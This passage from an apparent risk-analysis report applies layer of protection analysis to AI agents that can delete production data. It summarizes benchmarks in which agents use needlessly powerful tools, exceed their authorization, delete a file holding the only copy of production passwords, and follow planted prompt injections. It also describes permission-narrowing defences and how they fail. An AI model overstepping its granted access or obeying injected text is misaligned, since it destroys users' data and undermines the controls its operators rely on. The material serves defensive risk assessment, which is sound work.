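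Double counting is harder to spot when the frequency comes from a log. Suppose the company's records show that agents like this one send a deletion to the approval step 0.1 times a year. If those agents already had narrow credentials, that figure already reflects the reduction from them. An analyst who doesn't know this may enter 0.1 as the initiating event frequency and credit the credential again, which gives the same wrong answer of 0.00001.

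Chambers and Pearson describe this problem with records of human error. A site's existing safeguards will have affected its past error rates, so an analyst who takes further credit for them counts them twice. The source of a figure can be hard to trace. One engineer told the reviewers that the company had recorded the error probabilities in its risk assessment, but didn't know where they had come from and remembered only that the company had always used them.

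Logs from a mixture of agents cause a smaller version of the same error. Suppose 80% of the agents in a log had the narrow credential and 20% had full access, and that all of them attempted ten deletions a year. The average number that got past the credentials is:

**0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.08 a year**

If the analyst enters 2.08 and then credits the narrow credential in full, the result is 2.08 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002 losses a year, about a fifth of the correct figure. To avoid this, the analyst can separate the two groups' logs and enter the restricted agents' deletions directly, with no further credit for the credential.

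A log that includes refused commands avoids the problem, because the company can count the ten attempts directly and credit the credential as a protection layer. That figure may be too low for agents with more access, since an agent that has met several permission errors may stop trying to delete things.

A company could also make the opposite mistake by taking the figure of ten a year from agents with full access and forgetting to credit the narrow credential. It would then expect 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 losses a year, which is a hundred times too many, and might pay for safeguards it doesn't need.

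An analyst can also count the agent's working hours twice. If the agent makes its ten attempts while running for a quarter of the year, the count of ten already reflects those hours, so multiplying by 0.25 would wrongly reduce the result to 0.00025. Company F did something similar when it applied a factor of 0.43 to every cause for the time its tank spent filling. Chambers and colleagues said the number of transfers would have been a better measure for some of those causes.

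### A key that gets past every layer

So far the example has assumed that the agent always uses its own login. Suppose that once in 100 years it finds an administrator's key in a file and uses it to delete the production database. The key bypasses both the narrow credential's limits and the approval, and it can also delete the backups. All three have already occurred together in practice.

An analyst might add this as another cause, at 0.01 a year, but keep the usual credit for the approval and the backup. The new cause would then contribute 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 losses a year and raise the total from 0.001 to only 0.0011. This repeats Company G's error, because it gives credit for layers that the cause has disabled. In fact nothing stands between the key and the loss of the data, so the correct total is:

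**0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011 a year**

The company should expect to lose its records about once every 90 years, and the stray key accounts for more than 90% of the risk. Chambers compares adding up the causes to an "OR" gate in a fault tree, since any one of them alone can cause the accident.

The company would therefore gain more by moving the backup to an account that the administrator's key can't reach than by improving the narrow credential. Making the credential ten times better would reduce the total only from 0.011 to 0.0101. Moving the backup would make it work against both causes, so the stray key would contribute 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 losses a year and the total would fall to 0.002. That is less than a fifth of the current total but still misses the target. The company could reduce it further by searching for stray keys.

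The analyst also has to avoid counting the key twice as a cause. The company may have taken its figure of 0.1 successful deletions a year from a log that included deletions made with stray keys. If so, 0.01 of the 0.1 is due to the key and only 0.09 to the agent's own login, and the total is 0.09 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.0109. The difference is trivial here, but it would matter if stray keys caused most of the deletions in the log.

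To find such causes, HSE's guidance suggests drawing a diagram with the accident at the top and repeatedly asking how it could happen, without writing down any safeguards. Leaving them out makes it easier to notice causes that no safeguard covers. An analyst with the narrow credential in mind may think only about how it could fail. Asking instead how anything the agent can reach could delete the database makes a forgotten key an obvious answer.

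### Credit for both severity and frequency

A narrow credential may also reduce how much data the agent can destroy. Suppose the company gives its agent a role that can delete one table of old orders but no other production data. The company will tolerate losing that table once in 1,000 years, or 0.001 times a year, compared with 0.0001 times a year for losing all its records.

The analyst might reason that the worst likely loss is now one table, and so use the looser target of 0.001. The analyst might also credit the credential with blocking 99 in 100 attempts, which again gives 0.001 losses a year. The result meets the target, but it combines the frequency of one accident with the severity of another.

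The two accidents need separate calculations. For the loss of all the records, the credential blocks 99 in 100 attempts, so the frequency is 0.001 a year against a target of 0.0001. For the loss of the one table, the credential blocks nothing, because the agent has permission to delete it. If each of the agent's ten attempts works through the tables one by one, every attempt reaches the old orders, and only the approval and the backup can save them:

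**10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year**

| Accident | Credit for the credential | Losses a year | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of all records | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Loss of one table | None | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| The analyst's mixture of the two | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The company misses the first target by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100, but the mixed calculation passes. A limit can make one accident rarer and leave a smaller one in its place, but the analyst can't count both benefits in a single line.

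Similar double counting occurs in the chemical industry. Bridges and colleagues explain that some companies base their severity categories on how much material escapes and in what condition. Those categories already allow for the chance that the material ignites, that someone is nearby and that they die. An analyst who multiplies by those probabilities again will underestimate the risk. The reviewers of the fuel-depot studies suspected that Company F had done this, because its target may already have included the 0.5 probability of death that it entered separately.

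### Two controls that read one policy file

Suppose the company adds a gateway that checks the agent's commands before they reach production. Like the credential, the gateway lets through 1 in 100 deletions. If the two failed independently, 1 in 10,000 deletions would get past both, and the company would lose its records 10 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001 times a year.

But suppose a program generates both the credential's scope and the gateway's rules from one policy file. If somebody writes the wrong database name in that file, both controls will allow the deletion. To see how much this matters, assume that mistakes in the file account for half of each control's failures. The file then lets through 0.005 of the attempts regardless of how well the two controls work. The controls' separate faults coincide in only about 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025 of attempts, which is small enough to ignore.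 The company should therefore expect about:

**10 × 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005 losses a year**

This is half the risk without the gateway, but the analyst who multiplied the two PFDs would expect the gateway to reduce the risk by a factor of 100.

Even a small shared weakness can cancel most of the benefit. If the policy file caused only a tenth of each control's failures, it would still let through 0.001 of the attempts. The company would lose its records about 0.0001 times a year, which is roughly the target but ten times the figure for independent controls. Making the two programs more reliable would hardly help. The company would do better to write the gateway's rules separately, or at least to check the policy file before both programs load it.

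Under HSE's simplest rule, the credential and gateway would count as one layer with a PFD of 0.01, and the result would stay at 0.001 a year. This gives the gateway no credit, which is too harsh if most failures are separate. HSE also accepts a more detailed kind of study, which could give the gateway some credit. But most companies are unlikely to know what share of their failures would come from the policy file, so the simple rule is probably better for them.

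The same reasoning applies to a second approver. If a second engineer independently caught 9 in 10 of the deletions the first wrongly approved, the loss rate would fall from 0.001 to 0.0001 a year and the company would meet its target. But if both engineers read the same misleading summary written by the agent, the second might catch only 1 in 5. The rate would then be 0.0008 a year, eight times the target.

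### A procedure for counting each limit once

An analyst can avoid these errors with a few checks, most of which need only an extra column in the worksheet.

1. State in the initiating event whether the command has already got past the credential. If it has, give the credential no credit as a protection layer.
2. Next to each frequency, record where it came from and which limits the agents had at the time. Give no further credit for those limits. If the agents had different limits, separate their records.
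3. Give each limit its own row, and decide whether its benefit belongs in the frequency, the PFD or the severity. If it seems to belong in more than one, check whether the calculation is mixing two accidents.
4. List the files, keys, programs and people that each layer depends on. If two layers share one of them, merge the layers or use a fault tree to work out how often they fail together.
5. List the causes before thinking about safeguards. For each cause, cross out the layers that it disables, then add the results for all the causes.
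6. Choose the consequence and its target before crediting any limit. If a limit leaves a smaller loss possible, calculate the frequency of that loss separately.
7. Take each limit out of the calculation completely and see how much the result changes.

The last check can catch double counting that the others miss. Without the narrow credential, all ten attempts would reach the approval step, and the company would lose its records 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 times a year. The correct result with the credential is 0.001, so the credential makes the loss 100 times rarer, as expected if it lets through 1 attempt in 100. The double-counted result is 0.00001, which would mean the credential makes the loss 10,000 times rarer.

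## Experiments on what agents do with permissions they do not need

The worked example assumed that an agent tries to delete production data ten times a year. Experiments published in 2026 offer some evidence about a related quantity, the probability that an agent uses privileges it does not need during a task when nothing stops it. Most of these experiments give the agent both a narrow and a powerful option, so their rates do not include the effect of a credential blocking the agent. An analyst who starts from such a rate can therefore credit a narrow credential as a protection layer without counting its effect twice.

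### Choosing a tool that is too powerful

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks in eight domains, including databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each task comes with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three use only ordinary permissions, and the other three have far more power than the task requires. In one task, a user wants a higher request limit for a service in the staging environment. The agent can edit the staging settings or use an administrator's override that skips the normal checks. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, used the override straight away.

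The agent gets up to five turns. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as "service unavailable", and a second call succeeds. The powerful tools always work. The benchmark's main measure is the share of tasks in which the agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried all three ordinary ones. Across eleven models, this share ranged from about 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, and six models exceeded 30%. On database tasks alone, it ranged from 1.2% to 67.5%.

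The errors make some models much more likely to use powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 of the 544 tasks, but it chose one in 13 more after one ordinary tool had failed, and in another 35 after two had failed. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the benchmark on eight models for *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They also tested three small models without the errors. Removing the errors cut Qwen3-8B's use of powerful tools from 70.4% of tasks to 8.1%, and Qwen3-30B's from 87.7% to 6.1%, but Llama-3.1-8B's stayed at 12.9%.

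The rerun also showed that the benchmark's main measure misses some unnecessary uses of powerful tools. If an agent tries each of the three ordinary tools once, gets an error each time and then uses a powerful tool, the measure doesn't count it, although a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked. Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on this measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of tasks. A LOPA should use the higher figure, because an administrator's command can do the same damage however many alternatives the agent tried first.

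The rerun reproduced some of the original results more closely than others. The main rate fell from 9.7% in the original study to 5.7% in the rerun for GPT-5.2, and from 55.9% to 12.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Parkinson and colleagues note that the two studies ordered the tools and served the models differently. Each condition also had only one run, so chance may explain part of the gap, and any single rate from this benchmark is best treated as rough.

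### Exceeding a written limit

Many agents follow skills, which are written instructions for a type of task that also specify which actions are allowed. FORTIS, a benchmark by Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), tests whether models stay within those limits in email, online shopping and file management. It ranks skills and tools on five privilege levels, which the models can't see. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, first chose a skill for each of 600 requests. In a separate test of 1,543 requests, they received the right skill with its full document and chose the tools to carry it out.

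The models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of the skill choices and 45.2% to 66.6% of the tool choices. In a typical failure, the user asked how many emails were unread, and the skill let the agent see only message counts and basic details. The narrow tool required the name of a folder and an account. The model instead chose a tool that summarized the whole mailbox and required no inputs.

These failure rates include empty and unreadable answers, which can't delete anything. Without them, GPT-5.5's failure rate on skill choices drops from 51.2% to 30.5%. On tool choices, GPT-5.4 failed more often overall than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, but it chose excessive tools less often (43.8% of cases versus 58.8%).

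The wording of the request affected failure rates more than the choice of model did. The models failed on 3.3% to 16.7% of skill choices when the request made the necessary authority fairly clear, and on 75.3% to 87.3% when the wording suggested a broader scope than the task needed.

FORTIS doesn't carry out the actions that models choose, and its prompts don't include an instruction to use least privilege. It also scores tool choices strictly, counting any tool outside the expected set as over-privileged even if it is no more powerful than the expected ones. For online shopping, no model matched the expected set on more than 2.2% of requests. Li and colleagues attribute this to overlap among the shopping tools, but the answer key may be too narrow, since ten different models nearly always missed the expected set. Two of the researchers checked 200 requests from across the benchmark and agreed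 on 96.5%.

### Using privilege for an attacker

GrantBox tests what happens when an attacker tries to misuse an agent's permissions. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected agents to ten real tool servers with 122 tools for managing cloud machines, databases, email and files. They wrote 100 ordinary requests and 50 prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in material the agent will read. They tested each of four models on 500 combinations of a request and an injection in each of two modes.

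The attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent decided on each step after seeing the result of the last one, and 79.05% when it wrote a complete plan first. Attacks that aimed to destroy data succeeded 72.5% to 97.7% of the time, depending on the model and mode. The models sometimes asked for confirmation before an irreversible action, but not often enough to change the overall result.

These rates are probabilities per attack on an unprotected agent, since the study left out existing defences. An agent's own mistake is a different initiating event, and the study didn't measure how often agents misuse their permissions without an attacker, because it used ordinary requests only to carry the injections.

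### Overstepping on coding tasks

The experiment closest to the database example is probably *Overeager Coding Agents*, in which Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave harmless tasks to four coding products running six models. In one of the 500 scenarios, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and an old-looking file with the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four products deleted that file.

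Over about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI took at least one unauthorized action in 5.4% to 27.7% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which asks whether to continue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product it ran in. An analyst therefore needs a rate for the whole product. The low OpenHands rate already includes the effect of asking, so an analyst who uses it can't also credit the asking as a separate layer.

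Other benchmarks give very different rates. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) ran four models on 286 tasks based on real incidents, and the agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate for individual setups ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, according to *DelegationBench* (2026). Ordinary pressures caused more overstepping than malicious injections did, so GrantBox's high figures don't show that attackers are the main danger. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents deliberately incomplete instructions, and 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary.

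*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, by Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), tests whether a company could let an agent work out its own narrow credential. For each of the 120 terminal tasks in its benchmark, AuthBench, the model has to list the files it will need to read, change or run. Leading models often left out files they needed and included sensitive ones they didn't. With more reasoning, each model made its own type of mistake more consistently.

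The models did better when they first simulated the task to find every permission it might need, then reviewed the list to remove the excess. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little, and reduced successful attacks for every model. But a credential that the agent writes for itself is a poor protection layer. If the agent has confused staging with production, the same mistake may lead it to request access to production and later send the wrong command.

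Some tasks also have no single correct set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. For about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office software, several different sets of permissions were each sufficient, and none could be reduced further. A benchmark that accepts only one of these sets would count the others as mistakes.

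### Instructions and labels

A company can try to reduce an agent's use of surplus privilege by telling the agent to avoid it. Parkinson and colleagues compared two ways of doing this on ToolPrivBench. The first instructed the agent to prefer tools with the fewest permissions and, after an error, to retry at the same level. The second labeled each tool with its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each model used a powerful tool at any point.

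| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 74.4 | 67.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2 | 73.0 | 53.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4 | 66.7 | 71.7 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9 | 71.3 | 67.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

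The combination had its largest effect on GPT-5.2, reducing its use of powerful tools nearly sevenfold. For the five models that used these tools at the highest rates, the reduction was twofold or less. By comparison, each protection layer at Chambers' fictitious fuel depot reduces risk tenfold.

The results look much better on the benchmark's main measure than on overall use of powerful tools. With both the instruction and the labels, DeepSeek's main rate fell about twentyfold, from 18.6% to 0.9%, while its overall use fell only from 62.9% to 51.3%. Labels alone cut the main rate to 5.7%, but overall use rose because DeepSeek tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one in many more tasks.

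The researchers also tested labels that gave each tool's typical response time. These didn't reduce the main rate for any model, so the content of the privilege labels mattered, not just the extra text. But the privilege labels perfectly separated ordinary tools from powerful ones, which a company's own labels might not. When the researchers replaced 30% of the privilege values with random numbers, most of the benefit remained on the two small models they tested.

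Agents that use fewer powerful commands can also complete fewer tasks. Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate fell from 82.0% without labels to 45.2% with them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% without labels, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the failure, which is a safe response. The instruction to retry raised its completion rate to 32.0%.

An instruction belongs in the initiating event frequency because it changes which commands the agent issues. It shouldn't also count as an independent layer, since an agent that is mistaken about which database it is using can follow the instruction and still send the wrong command.

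### Training

General safety training doesn't seem to teach agents to avoid using permissions they don't need. Yang and colleagues tested a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. It raised one small Qwen model's refusal rate from 21.6% to 85.8%, but the model's main rate on ToolPrivBench also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers rewarded three small Qwen models for finishing tasks with ordinary tools and penalized them for using powerful ones too soon. Qwen3-8B's main rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on general tests. The training tasks were new, but as in the test, their ordinary tools failed once and then worked. The models may partly have learned that pattern, which real tools won't always follow.

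In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) let a small model run real commands in an isolated environment. They trained it on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. The model exceeded the authority its task needed in 4.56% of 2,896 attempts before training and in 0.79% afterwards. Both versions were instructed to use least privilege, so the nearly sixfold reduction was in addition to any effect of the instruction. The count included commands that the environment blocked, which suits a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) that treats the credential as a layer.

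The typical benefit may be smaller, because the researchers trained the model three times from different random starting points and ran the full test only on the best result. On a smaller test, that version completed 97.6% of tasks safely, and the other two about 86%.

### Taking the permission away

Removing the powerful tools from ToolPrivBench would necessarily reduce their use to zero, but none of these studies directly compares removing tools with instructing or training the agent. Parkinson et al. and Tu and Tu both conclude that companies still need enforced limits. That is reasonable, since even the best models sometimes ignored the instruction or exceeded their authority after training, but neither study measured how much safer enforcement would have been.

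A useful comparison would give the same agent the same tasks with and without the permission, and count every harmful action that took effect by any route. The result would depend partly on how the agent responds when it is denied access. ToolPrivBench excludes "permission denied" errors because it tests how agents respond to failures unrelated to privilege. It therefore can't show whether an agent denied access because its credential is too narrow stops, asks for help or looks for another credential.

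*Permission Denied* (2026) runs 12 coding agents on an existing set of terminal tasks while the operating system restricts their network access, files and privileges. It measures how these restrictions affect the agents' success and costs, but not how they affect the harm the agents cause. A company could use such figures to estimate the drawbacks of a restriction, but not how much it would lower the risk.

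### From a rate per task to a frequency per year

To get an initiating event frequency from a benchmark, an analyst needs at least two more numbers:

**harmful commands a year = tasks a year × probability of using surplus privilege × probability that the use is harmful**

Suppose an agent based on Qwen3-30B does 1,000 tasks a year that give it a choice between ordinary and powerful tools, and ordinary tools return errors in 2% of them. In Parkinson and colleagues' rerun, the model used a powerful tool in 6.1% of tasks without errors and 87.7% with them. The company should then expect:

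**1,000 × (0.98 × 0.061 + 0.02 × 0.877) = 77 uses a year**

An analyst who applied the 87.7% to every task would expect 877 uses, about eleven times as many. In ToolPrivBench the powerful tool normally completes the task the user requested, so even the 77 uses are not accidents. The initiating event frequency is about 0.8 a year if 1 use in 100 would destroy production data, and about 0.008 if 1 in 10,000 would. The experiments don't measure this probability, so the analyst has to guess it, and the guess could change the result more than the choice of model.

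The other benchmarks lack different numbers.

| Benchmark | Its rate is per | What the analyst still needs |
|---|---|---|
| FORTIS | Request, with no action carried out | How users word real requests, and how often the chosen tool would do harm |
| GrantBox | Attack that the agent reads | How many attacks reach the agent each year |
| Overeager coding agents | Task with a trap built into it | What share of real tasks contain such a trap |
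| AuthBench | List of permissions the model writes | How often the company uses such a list unchecked, and what harm the excess allows |

Benchmarks also use tasks chosen to tempt the agent. Qu and colleagues accepted a scenario only if a scripted careless agent triggered more traps than a cautious one. FORTIS makes its powerful tools easier to use, and ToolPrivBench leaves out areas such as music and sport, where few tools are powerful. This is sensible for comparing models, since researchers would learn little from a task that doesn't tempt the agent. But it probably makes the rates higher than they would be in routine work.

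A low measured rate can also mislead. In the 544 tasks with both the instruction and the labels, GPT-5.2 never used a powerful tool too early. If an event has probability p per task, the chance of seeing none in n independent tasks is about e^(−np), which is 5% when np = 3. Zero events in 544 tasks is therefore consistent, at 95% confidence, with a probability as high as 3 / 544, or about 0.55%. At that rate, an agent that does 10,000 similar tasks a year would use a powerful tool too early about 55 times. To show with the same confidence that the probability is below 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 tasks with no events.

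Finally, a rate applies only to the model and product researchers tested, and companies may replace both within months. A newer or larger model doesn't necessarily have a lower rate. In FORTIS, GPT-5.4 chose an excessive skill more often than GPT-5.4-mini, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so less often than Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company that changes its model should therefore treat the old rate as out of date, as a chemical plant reviews its risk estimates after changing a process.

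## Experiments on systems that narrow an agent's permissions

A company can put a program between an agent and its tools to refuse calls the task doesn't need, instead of instructing or training the agent to use less power. Researchers often test such programs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. The benchmark also includes prompt injections in the material the agent reads, so researchers can compare how many attacks succeed, and how many tasks the agent completes, with and without the program.

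In a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), it matters when the program that narrows the agent's permissions makes its decision. If it sets the permissions before the agent starts work, nothing the agent reads or misunderstands later can change them. Permissions fixed this way resemble a design feature, although something still has to refuse each forbidden call. A program that decides again at every step is more like an ordinary protection layer, because each decision is another chance to make a mistake.

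The difference is clearest when an agent keeps trying. Suppose a fixed policy wrongly allows deletion in 1% of tasks. An agent that attempts 50 deletions in every task still succeeds in only 1% of tasks. A judge with an independent 1% chance of wrongly allowing each deletion would let at least one of the 50 through in about 40% of tasks.

### Scopes calculated from a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the narrowest OAuth scopes for a task. It starts from each service's documentation of which operations each scope permits, and ranks one scope as broader than another if it permits everything the other does and more. The agent submits a plan of operations, and a solver finds the set of scopes that covers them with the lowest total penalty. A scope's penalty is higher if it permits more operations. Scopes overlap, so the choice isn't obvious. In Google Calendar, for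 example, 24 of the 37 operations fall under more than one scope.

The user then approves or refuses the scopes. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials, gives the agent only a session token, and checks every call before forwarding it. If a planted message leads an agent with read-only access to try to delete an email, the agent's new plan triggers a request for broader access, which the user can refuse.

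The study tests whether the scopes are as narrow as possible, but doesn't measure attack success. It also compares the solver with language models that choose scopes themselves. Three commercial models found the narrowest set in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models in 20% to 34%. The solver also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that permitted 50 operations when 32 would have been enough.

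MiniScope added little delay. Tasks that used several applications took 5.23 seconds with MiniScope and 4.91 seconds without it. They took 20.5 seconds when a language model chose the scopes.

Even the narrowest scope may be too broad. MiniScope can't stop an agent from misusing an operation within an approved scope, such as deleting the wrong calendar event. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* also points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the solver's best answer is unique. A more serious problem is that the plan comes from the agent, so if the agent confuses staging with production, the permissions will reflect that mistake, just as they would if the agent wrote its own credential.

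### Calls derived from the user's request

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, a system in which the user signs the text of the task and each service involved receives a copy. A language model at each service translates the text into simple code. A fixed procedure then uses that code, not the agent's plan, to work out the exact calls the service should expect.

For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account. If the balance is $1,200, Chase expects a payment of $300 to that card. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the agent tries to pay $301 or pay someone else, Chase asks the user before going ahead.

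The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using an unnecessary tool or skipping a condition. When the instructions were complete, PAuth allowed all 100 tasks and stopped all 634 calls so that the service could ask the user about them. Blocking these calls therefore depends on the user giving the right answer. With the original wording, only 71 tasks went through without a question to the user, because the others referred to a file or left out a detail such as the time of a booking.

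The translation cost an average of 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task, depending on the model, and each service has to pay for its own translation. Each service also sees the text of the user's request.

PAuth assumes clear instructions and a user who reviews each task carefully. Surapani and colleagues warn that it can be unclear how to divide a task into permissions. The agent can also rewrite the instructions to avoid later questions, replacing a vague reference with a specific one and asking the user to approve the new text. If the agent replaced "the broken database" with the name of the production database and the user missed the mistake, the agent would receive permission to delete the production database.

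*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents. Its system sets a limit on authority for the whole task before the agent reads any text from the repository. Helper agents get their authority from within that limit.

### Policies that change during the run

An agent often can't tell at the start what access it will need. For example, a user might ask it to carry out the to-do list in an email. The agent won't know that it has to summarise other messages and post the summary on Slack until it reads the email.

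*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent's permissions with a policy that can change as the agent works. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent reads anything else. The rules list the permitted tools and arguments, such as a search for emails with one sender and subject. The model can then propose new rules based on what the tools return.

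In the May 2026 version, a logic program called an SMT solver checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. If not, Progent applies the new rules automatically; otherwise, they need approval. In the example, adding the Slack tool requires approval, but restricting it to the user's own Slack account doesn't. This addresses a weakness described in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), in which text planted by an attacker leads the model to loosen the rules. But the solver only detects that the rules would be loosened, so somebody still has to refuse the change.

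Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though Progent approved every expansion of permissions automatically in this test. The rate was 2.5% when the first rules stayed fixed for the whole task, and 0% when expansions required human approval, but the researchers assumed a careful reviewer who would reject a malicious recipient.

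On another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those the task needed. The agent completed about as many tasks as before on both benchmarks.

AgenTRIM (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) makes a new permission decision at every step. Before deployment, it examines the agent's code and runs test prompts to list the available tools. In tests on 500 agent configurations, it missed 0.3% of tools and listed none that didn't exist. By default, it labels tools that make lasting changes as high-risk.

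If the agent proposes only low-risk tools at a given step, AgenTRIM lets it keep access to all of them. If the agent proposes only high-risk tools, it gets access to just those tools. If it proposes both kinds, AgenTRIM limits it to the low-risk tools, and the high-risk calls must wait for a later step. A language model then judges each high-risk call using a short summary of the task's progress.

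The filter permits whatever tools the agent proposed, so on its own it never blocks a step made up entirely of high-risk calls. The protection therefore depends on the judge. The summary is partly based on the tools' outputs, so text planted in them could mislead the judge as well as the agent.

Betser and colleagues report that AgenTRIM substantially reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo while the agent still completed most of its work. They also report that it balanced security and task completion better than leading alternatives, but they took the alternatives' results from other papers. Tasks took about 1.85 times as long with AgenTRIM, compared with three to nine times as long with two of the alternatives.

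### What the defences leave open

A low attack success rate may reflect a cautious agent rather than a tight policy, because the defence is tested only on calls the agent makes. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by sending calls directly to the defence. Its 10,471 tests, generated from AgentDojo's tasks, include calls each task needs and calls it doesn't.

In one task, the agent reads a landlord's notice and raises the monthly rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the rules, Progent allowed the correct payment but would also have allowed 0, 0.01 or 12,000. CaMeL, a defence that tracks where data comes from, refused all four amounts. Permission Assistant, in which a model judges each call against the user's request, allowed only the correct one.

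The study's main measure is the share of unneeded calls that a defence allows, weighted by harm. An unneeded read counts as 1, and an irreversible action that affects other people or moves money counts as 27. In the table, Claude Sonnet 5 makes the decisions or writes the policy. AC4A writes one access policy per task, while Auto mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code, judges each call.

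| Defence | When it sets the limits | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Legitimate calls refused | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | At each call | 8.1% | 8.8% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | Before the run | 9.0% | 41.5% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Before the run, with updates | 10.3% | 22.7% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | Before the run | 11.1% | 30.9% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
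| Claude Code's Auto mode | At each call | 30.1% | 1.3–2.5%, on a smaller set | 92.4% | 89.0% |

All five defences did better than a list of permitted tools that ignores arguments, which allowed 35.5%. A list with the exact arguments, written from the benchmark's answers, allowed only 0.2%, so the tasks don't require the extra access. The differences among the first four defences are within the statistical uncertainty. AgentDojo's own checks confirmed only 27% of the labels that mark which calls a task needs, and the rest came from the researchers' rules.

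The two defences that set their limits before the run lost the most tasks. The defences differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that fixed permissions are impractical. With its first policy frozen, Progent let through 88.8% of necessary calls, compared with 90.2% when the policy could be updated. But the frozen policy also allowed 16.0% of unneeded calls by the harm-weighted measure, compared with 10.3% with updates. Fixed permissions are harder for an attacker to influence, but they can be looser, because the model has to write them before it is clear which file or account the agent will need.

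### From attack success to a failure probability

Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. Progent's probability of failure on demand (PFD) can be estimated as the share of otherwise successful attacks that still succeed, which is 1.0 / 39.9 = 0.025. This is a better estimate than the 1.0% rate, which includes the roughly 60% of attacks that failed without Progent and so may never have tested it.

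Confusing the two figures counts the agent's own resistance to attacks twice. If an agent reads 100 attacks a year, the benchmark suggests that 39.9 would succeed without Progent and 1 would succeed with it. An analyst who entered 39.9 as the initiating event frequency and 0.01 as the PFD would expect only 0.4 successful attacks a year, because both inputs already reflect that resistance.

The table gives the figures closest to a PFD. Ajar's results are the share of benchmark attacks for which a defence would have allowed every call the attack needed.

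| Test | Calculation | Estimated PFD |
|---|---|---|
| Progent with a GPT-4o agent, AgentDojo | 1.0 / 39.9 | 0.025 |
| Progent with a GPT-4o agent, ASB | 3.9 / 70.3 | 0.055 |
| Progent with a Claude Sonnet 4 agent, AgentDojo | 0.5 / 6.8 | 0.074 |
| Progent in Ajar | 34 / 609 | 0.056 |
| Claude Code's Auto mode in Ajar | 74 / 581 | 0.13 |
| PAuth | 0 / 634 | Below 0.005 or 0.03, depending on the sample size |

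Both limits for PAuth are at 95% confidence. The lower one treats the 634 forbidden calls as independent tests, but PAuth derives its rules once per task, so one bad translation could affect every call in that task. The sample is then closer to 100, which gives a limit of 3 / 100 = 0.03.

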